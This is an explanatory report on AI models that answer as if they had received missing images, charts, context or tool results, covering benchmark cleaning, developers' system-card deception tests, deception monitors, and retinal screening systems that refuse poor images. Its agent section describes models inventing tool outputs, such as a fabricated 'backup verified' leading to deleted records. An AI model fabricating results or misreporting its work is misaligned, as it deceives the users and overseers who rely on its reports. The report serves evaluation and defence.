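Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean to make comparisons fairer. Every model in the comparison first takes the benchmark without images. The researchers then delete each question that at least one model answered correctly, and test all the models on the rest with images. This removed about three quarters of the questions:

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
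|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 15.4% | 22.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 41.1% | 39.1% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 67.1% | 68.2% | 72.8% |

The number of questions B-Clean deletes makes the benchmarks look worse than they are, since some of those questions were only answered correctly by luck. If three models guess independently on a perfect four-option question, one that nobody can answer without the picture, the chance that all of them are wrong is (3/4)³, or 42%. B-Clean would delete the other 58% of such questions, and with ten models it would delete 94%. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that scores on the remaining questions are only useful for comparing the models that took part.

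GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed places on two of the benchmarks, but the differences are too small to support the researchers' interpretation that text had inflated the original rankings. The two models were about five questions apart on the cleaned MMMU-Pro and 0.4 points apart on the original MedXpertQA-MM. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after.

The cleaned scores are more useful for judging whether models use an image when they have one. On MMMU-Pro, the models answered 67–73% of the remaining questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. No model had answered any of these questions correctly from the text alone, so they must have got the answers largely from the images. On MicroVQA, the scores were close to the 20% expected from guessing. Either the models made little use of the microscope images, or the remaining questions were too hard for them.

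The mirage score doesn't show whether a model uses an image when it receives one. A model that could guess half the answers without the images may still examine every image it gets. Asadi and colleagues say they aren't claiming that models never use images. The experiments with blurred and blank images described earlier are better evidence, and in those, models disregarded the image in some tasks but not in others.

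A correct answer and a detailed explanation are also weak evidence that a model used the image. In the tests without images, the models usually explained their answers by describing visual features, and the researchers noticed no difference between these explanations and those based on real pictures.

### The developers' own tests

Before the Stanford study, OpenAI had tested models on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, with all the charts removed. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported that its earlier model o3 had still given confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes this test and two related ones. In one, every web browsing tool was broken, and in the other, agents received programming tasks with an obstacle they couldn't overcome, such as missing network access.

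The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December, gives results for the next two versions:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing charts | 87% | 9% | – | – |
| Missing charts, strict answer format | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing charts, flexible answer format | – | – | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
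| Impossible programming tasks | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |

The figures are for each model's reasoning version. The rows for missing charts may not be fully comparable, because the first document counts responses classified as deceptive and the second counts attempts to answer. But the rate rose sharply from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, which were given the same test.

OpenAI found that strict instructions were partly responsible. If a prompt includes "Only output an integer", the model can't both follow that instruction and explain that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 tended to follow the instruction. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose by 20 points when the format was flexible, and GPT-5.1 did equally well with both formats.

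Over the same period, deception in ordinary use fell from 7.7% of responses for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's automated monitoring. An overall figure can therefore improve while a model gets much worse at noticing missing images, so developers need to test for that separately.

GPT-5's 9% also seems to conflict with the Stanford study, which includes GPT-5 among its models and reports an average above 60%. Several differences between the tests can explain most of this:

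- OpenAI tested only questions about charts. Phantom-0 has 20 categories, and many of its questions are short everyday requests, such as identifying a plant.
- OpenAI tested the reasoning version of GPT-5, while the Stanford rates also cover versions of the models with little or no reasoning.
- OpenAI counted answers that a classifier judged deceptive. In the Stanford study, any answer that expressed no doubt and didn't mention a missing image counted as a mirage.
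- OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with missing images, so its test resembled the training.

The 60% is also an average over many models, so GPT-5's rate in the Stanford test may have been different. Neither number is a general rate of mirages. In OpenAI's later results, the same test gave 54% or 89% for one model, depending on the answer format.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) doesn't include the missing-chart test among its main safety evaluations. It reports deception in conversations that resemble ordinary use, a kind of measure that had improved while the missing-chart results got worse. It does report a related weakness in conversations about health, where GPT-5.4 asked for more details much less often than GPT-5.2 and did worse when information might be missing.

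Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a broader test with two sets of 500 prompts. In the first, the user asks the model to run code, open a file or search a database, but hasn't connected a tool for it. In the second, some of the context is missing. For example, the prompt names an attachment that isn't there, refers to an earlier conversation that never took place, or contains an unfilled template placeholder. Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of invented answers in both sets.

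The comparison is unfair to Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic chose the prompts because Opus 4.6 tended to invent answers to them. Anthropic notes that this makes the model's rate of invented answers higher than it would be on ordinary prompts. The result therefore doesn't measure how much Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 or how often users will get invented answers.

Anthropic was still reporting part of this measure in May 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on missing context, but the table of contents no longer lists a heading for missing tools or for invented input in general. To track either company's progress across versions, a buyer has to check which tests the company kept each time.

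### Why models answer anyway

One proposed cause is the training data. Asadi and colleagues point out that each training example for a multimodal model typically contains an image, a question and the correct answer. If the model can guess the answer from the question alone, training rewards it whether or not it uses the image. If every question about an image is accompanied by that image, the model never gets an example in which the correct response is to say that the image is missing. Whisper's developers faced a similar problem with silence.

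The wording of a question can lead a model to answer as if it had received an image. One Phantom-0 question asks what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray. In the text that models learn from, the answer to such a question usually names a type of fracture and rarely points out that the X-ray is missing. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is an inference from how models behave. Researchers could test it by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes examples with missing images.

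Scoring can also encourage models to answer when an image is missing. Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that guesses among four options will get 0.25 points per question on average, while one that admits the image is missing will get none. Reinforcement learning can create the same incentive. OpenAI writes that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick imperfect graders, because successful attempts receive a high reward.

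Subtracting a point for each wrong answer changes the incentive. Anthropic already does this when it tests models on obscure facts, by subtracting the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones. If *p* is the probability of being right, answering then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 50%. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark in the table of mirage scores, accuracy without images was below 50%. Under this rule, every one of those models would have scored better by abstaining throughout than by answering every question.

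Some evidence suggests that rewards matter. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks it couldn't complete, including questions whose images had been removed, and rewarded it for admitting this. GPT-5 did far better than o3 on missing charts. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training may not explain all of the improvement, but the improvement is large enough that the training probably helped. The later rise shows that the behaviour can get worse again in the next version, even when the developer knows about it.

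### Remedies

Training with missing inputs is the most direct remedy, but only the company that develops the model can do it. Developers who build products with the model can change the prompt. The results for GPT-5.2 suggest that a prompt should always allow a response such as "no image", even if the program otherwise needs an integer. LLaVA-1.5 also recognised far more unanswerable questions when its instructions included a word for them. But a better prompt is not enough, since GPT-5.2 still attempted an answer in 54% of cases when the format was flexible.

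Another approach is to compare the model's answer with the one it gives without the image. If the two are much the same, the image probably made no difference. Asadi and colleagues report on a companion study in which they built this check into a system for heart images. The system's individual models had mirage rates similar to those in the main study. The complete system, which also rephrased questions and compared different kinds of data, had a rate of zero with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. These are the developers' own results on one kind of medical system, so it isn't clear how well the method would work elsewhere.

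Comparing one answer given with the image to one given without it is unreliable, because mirages vary. Gemini 3 Pro described a missing newspaper as Spanish under one setting and Chinese under another, so two answers can differ even if neither is based on an image. A reliable check has to generate several answers with the image and several without, then compare how often each conclusion appears. This multiplies the computation needed for each question. It can also wrongly flag an answer as a mirage when the image only confirms what was likely anyway, as with a normal chest X-ray.

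Ordinary software can easily catch the simplest cases. The program that sends the request can count the images in it and stop with an error if the user's question requires one and there are none. This makes the failure visible without relying on the model. The program has to count the images themselves rather than trust a line in the prompt about the number of attachments, because that line can be wrong, and the Stanford experiment shows that a wrong one makes mirages more likely. The check doesn't help if an image arrives blank or damaged, or if it shows the wrong patient.

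Asadi and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely repeat benchmark tests with each kind of input removed and report the difference. They also want benchmarks to stay private or change regularly, since models can learn public questions from the internet. But private questions alone don't solve the problem. The text-only model did best on a private test set because the questions followed the same patterns as the public ones.

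### When an agent invents a tool result

An AI agent works in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a command to open a file. Other software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses it to decide on the next step. Because the result is text, a language model can write the same kind of text itself.

Anthropic found that when users asked its earlier models to run a command but no tool was connected, the models frequently wrote both a tool request and a made-up result, in the format a real tool would have used. Mythos Preview instead responded that it had no such tool and offered an alternative, such as a command users could run themselves.

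In these tests, nothing happened afterwards because the model had no tools. But an agent that has lost only one of several tools can do real damage. Suppose a company asks an agent to free up disk space by deleting old customer records, after checking that the backup is complete. The program that checks backups has stopped responding, but the command for deleting files still works. If the model writes "backup verified, 0 errors" where the result should be, it will most likely delete the records even though the backup was never checked.

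An invented result also affects later steps, because it stays in the text that the model receives at each step and the model will tend to treat it as established. If the agent then writes a summary for a colleague or another agent, the summary will probably state that the backup was verified and omit anything that would reveal the missing check. Asadi and colleagues describe the same danger in hospitals, where an image could get lost inside a larger system and an invented finding could pass into reports and treatment decisions.

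The tests with broken browsing tools come closest to measuring this. Each attempt to use the browser returned an error, which was a clear sign of failure, yet OpenAI classified 61% of o3's responses and about 9% of GPT-5.2's as deceptive. The lower rate is a large improvement, but it still matters because an agent may work through hundreds of steps without anyone checking them. A model could also have more trouble recognising that a tool is broken if the tool returns nothing or an outdated page instead of an error.

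Missing input can also lead an agent to do unnecessary work. In some of OpenAI's programming tests, the task didn't match the code the agent was given, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole program from scratch. OpenAI calls this unintended but arguably benign, because the model made a real attempt and didn't falsely claim success. In a company, though, someone would have to notice that the new program isn't the one they asked the agent to fix.

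It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. OpenAI used an automated monitor to read its models' reasoning in conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. In a check of its accuracy, about 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive responses. The flagged responses cover many kinds of deception, some minor, so the share that involves invented tool results must be smaller.

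Invented tool results are easier to catch than invented images, because the software that runs the tools can log every command and its output. It can then check the results in the agent's text against the log and flag any that have no matching entry. The software can also stop the model from writing anything in the format of a tool result, and require a successful entry in the log before it carries out an action that can't be undone. In the example with the customer records, the delete command would then fail, because the log contains no completed backup check.

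## Retinal screening systems that refuse images they cannot grade

IDx-DR, a system that looks for eye disease in people with diabetes, checks the quality of retinal photographs before making a diagnosis. If they are too dark or blurred, it reports "insufficient quality" and gives no diagnosis. This prevents it from reporting made-up findings, as other models did when there was no scan, but it leaves some patients without a result.

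In diabetic retinopathy, diabetes damages the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Early treatment can prevent blindness, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). Their trial led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise IDx-DR in 2018, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now calls it LumineticsCore, according to the 2026 review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*.

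### How IDx-DR checks photographs

IDx-DR needs two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. Staff in the trial took all the photographs with the same model of camera, the Topcon NW400. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* describes the FDA's decision as covering the algorithm's use with a Topcon camera. Restricting the camera is a simple way to avoid the kind of mismatch in units and scaling that can ruin a heart trace.

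The system has two separate programs. The first checks whether the photographs show the right part of the retina and whether the focus, colour balance and exposure are good enough. It takes a few seconds and, if the photographs fail, tells the operator whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality. The second program runs only if the photographs pass. It looks for signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them into a single result for the patient.

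If the photographs fail the quality check, the operator can try up to three times. After that, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and can try up to three more times. A fast check is useful because the patient is still at the camera. In the trial, 64.7% of participants needed no retakes, and 23.6% needed the eye drops.

### What the trial found

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites in the United States. The camera operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took more detailed pictures of the same people, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing what IDx-DR had found. The specialists completed a grading for 852 people:

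| IDx-DR result | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Insufficient quality | 10 | 23 |

"Disease" here means retinopathy that is more than mild, or swelling at the centre of the retina. IDx-DR gave a result for 819 of the 852 people, or 96.1%. Its reported sensitivity (the share of people with the disease that it detected) was 87.2%, and its reported specificity (the share of people without the disease that it cleared) was 90.7%. The specificity is slightly higher than the 89.5% (556 of 621) calculated from the table because the researchers corrected for having recruited extra people at high risk.

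Both figures leave out the 33 people whose photographs IDx-DR refused, and the safety of a refusal depends on what the clinic does next. If the clinic sent these people home, it would find 173 of the 208 people with the disease, or 83%. If it referred all of them to a specialist, it would find 183, or 88%, but 23 of the referrals would be unnecessary.

A photograph can also pass the check without showing the disease. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% in an earlier laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower figure in the trial partly to the reference photographs, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as those IDx-DR received. In the laboratory test, the experts had graded the same photographs as the software, so damage outside the frame didn't lower its measured sensitivity.

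Abràmoff founded IDx, the company that made the system and funded the trial. To limit the company's influence, an outside firm locked the software before the trial began and kept the results from the company until the end.

### When operators can't try again

A German study shows how much the retakes and eye drops matter. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) used the system on 875 patients of a diabetes hospital between 2020 and 2021. To imitate a busy practice, they didn't widen anyone's pupils and didn't allow retakes after IDx-DR refused a set of photographs.

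IDx-DR gave a result for only 63.4% of the patients. It refused the photographs of 26.1%, and the staff couldn't get an image for the other 10.5%. In the American trial, 96.1% of participants got a result, but only 64.7% needed no retakes, which is close to the 63.4% here. The patients and some of the cameras were different, so the match may be partly a coincidence. But much of the gap in results probably comes from what the staff could do after a first attempt failed.

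Patients whose photographs IDx-DR rejected were 61 years old on average, compared with 46 for those who got a diagnosis. The system could analyse photographs from only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 millimetres. Cataracts, which cloud the lens, were another common obstacle.

Some of the people who most needed a diagnosis were among the hardest to photograph. Of 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, 37% yielded no image, compared with 10.5% of all patients. For the right eye the figure was 32%, but that difference was not statistically significant. Hunfeld and colleagues examined each factor separately, so age or small pupils could explain the link. A clinic that waits when a result is missing could still overlook serious cases.

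IDx-DR refused fewer of a medical student's photographs as the student gained practice with the camera. It refused 46.9% on the first day and none by the fourth, but 18.8% after a break of 196 days. A clinic that screens only a few patients a month may therefore not match the refusal rate its staff achieved right after training.

Passing the quality check didn't guarantee an accurate grade. Among the patients with a result, IDx-DR rated the disease as more severe than the examining doctor did in 41.0% of cases and less severe in 4.8%. Overrating is the safer error in screening, but it uses up specialist appointments the system is supposed to save.

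### Refused patients in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy also refuses poor images. When Google tried it in 11 Thai clinics, Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, with accuracy above 90%.

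*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports on observations and interviews at clinics where a retinal screening system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained the system on high-quality scans and set it to refuse anything below a certain standard, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The paper describes a tension between the model's quality threshold and the images that clinics with limited resources can produce.

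Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who couldn't easily take time off work or didn't have a car. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing images. The system also had to upload every image, so slow internet connections caused delays. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten people in the first two hours.

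In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) explains that the researchers changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's medical records, and patients were no longer referred automatically. The model's threshold could stay the same because a rejection no longer automatically meant that the patient had to travel.

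A larger trial of the system in Thailand's national screening programme enrolled patients from December 2018 to March 2020. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients and reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy. Regional specialists also checked every image as a precaution. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients, but this figure combines people with signs of disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how many were referred only because their images were ungradable. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the trial, lists more objective decisions about ungradable images among the possible advantages that the trial did not settle.

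Without an autonomous screening system, even one that refuses some images, patients often get no examination at all. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a 2026 paper, cites a randomised trial called ACCESS, in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. However, young people are probably the easiest group to photograph, because they tend to have wide pupils and clear lenses.

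### How strict a check should be

A stricter check stops more bad images but also refuses more good ones. Suppose that a clinic takes 1,000 images, of which 50 are unreadable. A check that rejects 90% of the unreadable images and 10% of the readable ones will refuse 45 + 95 = 140 images. Of these, 95 were usable, and 5 unreadable images still get through. The following table compares this check with a more lenient and a stricter one, using made-up error rates:

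| Check | Unreadable images rejected | Readable images rejected | Total refused | Unreadable images let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 35 (70%) | 19 (2%) | 54 | 15 |
| Medium | 45 (90%) | 95 (10%) | 140 | 5 |
| Strict | 49 (98%) | 190 (20%) | 239 | 1 |

Going from the lenient to the medium check stops 10 more unreadable images and refuses 76 more usable ones, or about 8 for each unreadable image stopped. Going from medium to strict refuses about 24 more usable images for each unreadable one stopped. Whether a stricter check is worthwhile depends on the harm each mistake does. An unreadable image that gets through can hide a blinding disease if the patient has one. If a quarter of the patients do, the 5 unreadable images that pass the medium check will hide about one case on average.

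The consequences of a needless refusal vary much more. With IDx-DR, it may mean a retake that lasts a minute, while in the Thai clinics it at first meant a trip to another clinic. Developers can therefore use a stricter check if the clinic can handle refusals quickly.

The share of refusals that are needless also depends on image quality. If 200 of the 1,000 images were unreadable, the medium check would refuse 180 of them and 80 readable ones, so 31% of the 260 refusals would be needless, down from 68%. But 20 unreadable images would get through instead of 5. A developer who measures the check in a well-lit clinic can't assume the same results elsewhere.

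Ophthalmologists and screening systems sometimes disagree about which images are unreadable. Hunfeld and colleagues had ophthalmologists grade the same photographs as IDx-DR. For 5.1% of the available images, the doctors could make a diagnosis but the system refused. For another 2.8%, the system gave a diagnosis from photographs that the doctors considered inadequate, which is more of a concern. But the doctors' judgement isn't a perfect standard, since each image had only one human grader.

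### Why a classifier can be confident about nonsense

IDx-DR's quality check tests for faults that its developers anticipated, such as poor focus, but an image may have faults that nobody thought of. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it has the right form but is unlike the model's training data, and they have looked for general ways to detect such inputs.

The simplest method uses the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a score *f* for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed taking the highest of these probabilities,

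*s*(*x*) = max over *y* of exp(*f*_*y*(*x*)) / Σₖ exp(*f*_*k*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. If *s*(*x*) is at or below a chosen threshold, the software flags the input *x* as unsuitable.

This method's weakness is that the probabilities always add up to 1. A classifier that can only answer "disease" or "no disease" has to divide all of the probability between the two, even if it receives a photograph of a carpet. If an ordinary retinal photograph scores 4 for "disease" and 1 for "no disease", the probability of disease is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹), or 95%. If the carpet scores −6 and −9, neither answer fits well, but the probability of disease is still 95% because it depends only on the difference between the scores. The exponential function also turns small differences between scores into large differences between probabilities.

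Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the method by giving classifiers input from a different source than their training data. The last column below is the area under the ROC curve for telling normal from unsuitable input, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Classifier's training data | Unsuitable input | Average top probability for the unsuitable input | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 0.90 |
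| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 92% | 0.85 |
| Handwritten digits | Other handwritten characters | 86% | 0.96 |
| Photographs of 10 kinds of object | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| Newspaper text | Blog posts | 93% | 0.61 |

When given random noise, the digit classifier was on average 91% confident in the digit it chose. The method still worked fairly well because the classifier was usually even more confident about real digits. A user who sees only "91%" can't know this, so the developers have to choose the threshold by comparing the model's confidence on normal and unsuitable input.

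The method did much worse when a classifier trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text was given blog posts, which resemble newspaper text more than noise resembles a digit. Hospitals are likely to have the same difficulty, because a retinal photograph from an unfamiliar camera looks much like the training images. The model's confidence may hardly change even if the new colours affect the diagnosis.

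*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that this baseline was still hard to beat as a general-purpose method five years later. Researchers have tried to improve on it by rescaling the scores, combining several models, or training on examples of unsuitable input. Such training gives the model some practice at identifying input that fits none of its categories, but the examples can't cover everything that might go wrong.

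Confidence is harder to judge in models that generate text, because they assign a probability to each token and not to the answer as a whole. Whisper's rule for silence relies partly on these probabilities, so it fails on stock phrases, in which each token is highly probable. A vision-language model could likewise assign a high probability to every word of a standard X-ray report without having received an X-ray. For these models, checking the input is safer than checking how confident the output is.

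### Testing a whole batch

Some problems are easier to detect in many images than in one. If a clinic buys a new camera that makes every picture slightly darker, each picture may look normal on its own. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tests methods that compare a batch of new inputs with a batch of earlier ones and raise an alarm if the two probably come from different sources.

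An image contains too many numbers to compare directly, so the software first reduces each one to a few. The approach that worked best overall used the outputs of a trained classifier for this. For each output, the software then finds the largest gap between the two batches,

*Z* = max over *z* of |*F*_old(*z*) − *F*_new(*z*)|,

where *F*(*z*) is the share of images with an output of at most *z*. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If there are *K* outputs, the test has to be *K* times as strict for each, because more comparisons mean more false alarms.

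Suppose a screening model outputs only the probability of disease. In the past, 76% of images scored 0.5 or less, but only 55% of images from the new camera do, so *Z* is at least 0.21. At the usual 5% significance level and with a large set of old images, *Z* has to exceed about 1.36/√*n* for *n* new images to raise an alarm. This threshold is 0.30 for 20 images, so a *Z* of 0.21 would not raise one. For 200 images it is about 0.10, so the software would detect the change. A small clinic might screen for months before it had enough images.

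Rabanser and colleagues note that their method can't tell whether a single input is unsuitable, so it can't replace a check like the one in IDx-DR. An alarm also doesn't necessarily mean something is wrong. The clinic may have started to see older patients, who have more disease. To find out whether a change is harmful, they suggest picking the inputs that look most typical of the new batch, having someone label them correctly, and measuring the model's accuracy on them.

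### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. Article 13 requires the developer to supply instructions for use, including specifications for the input data where appropriate. For a retinal screening system, these could state the camera, the number of photographs and the minimum image quality. Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Article 26 requires an organisation that controls the input data, such as a hospital, to ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

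These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported that month. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

The US FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It recommends that companies applying for authorisation describe a device's inputs, including compatible equipment and imaging procedures. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but companies usually have good reason to follow it.

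Neither the AI Act nor the draft guidance limits how many usable images a system may refuse. A company can therefore report high accuracy on the images its system accepts while many patients go without a result. To compare two systems, a clinic needs to know each system's refusal rate with the clinic's own staff and cameras, and how many of the refused patients had the disease.
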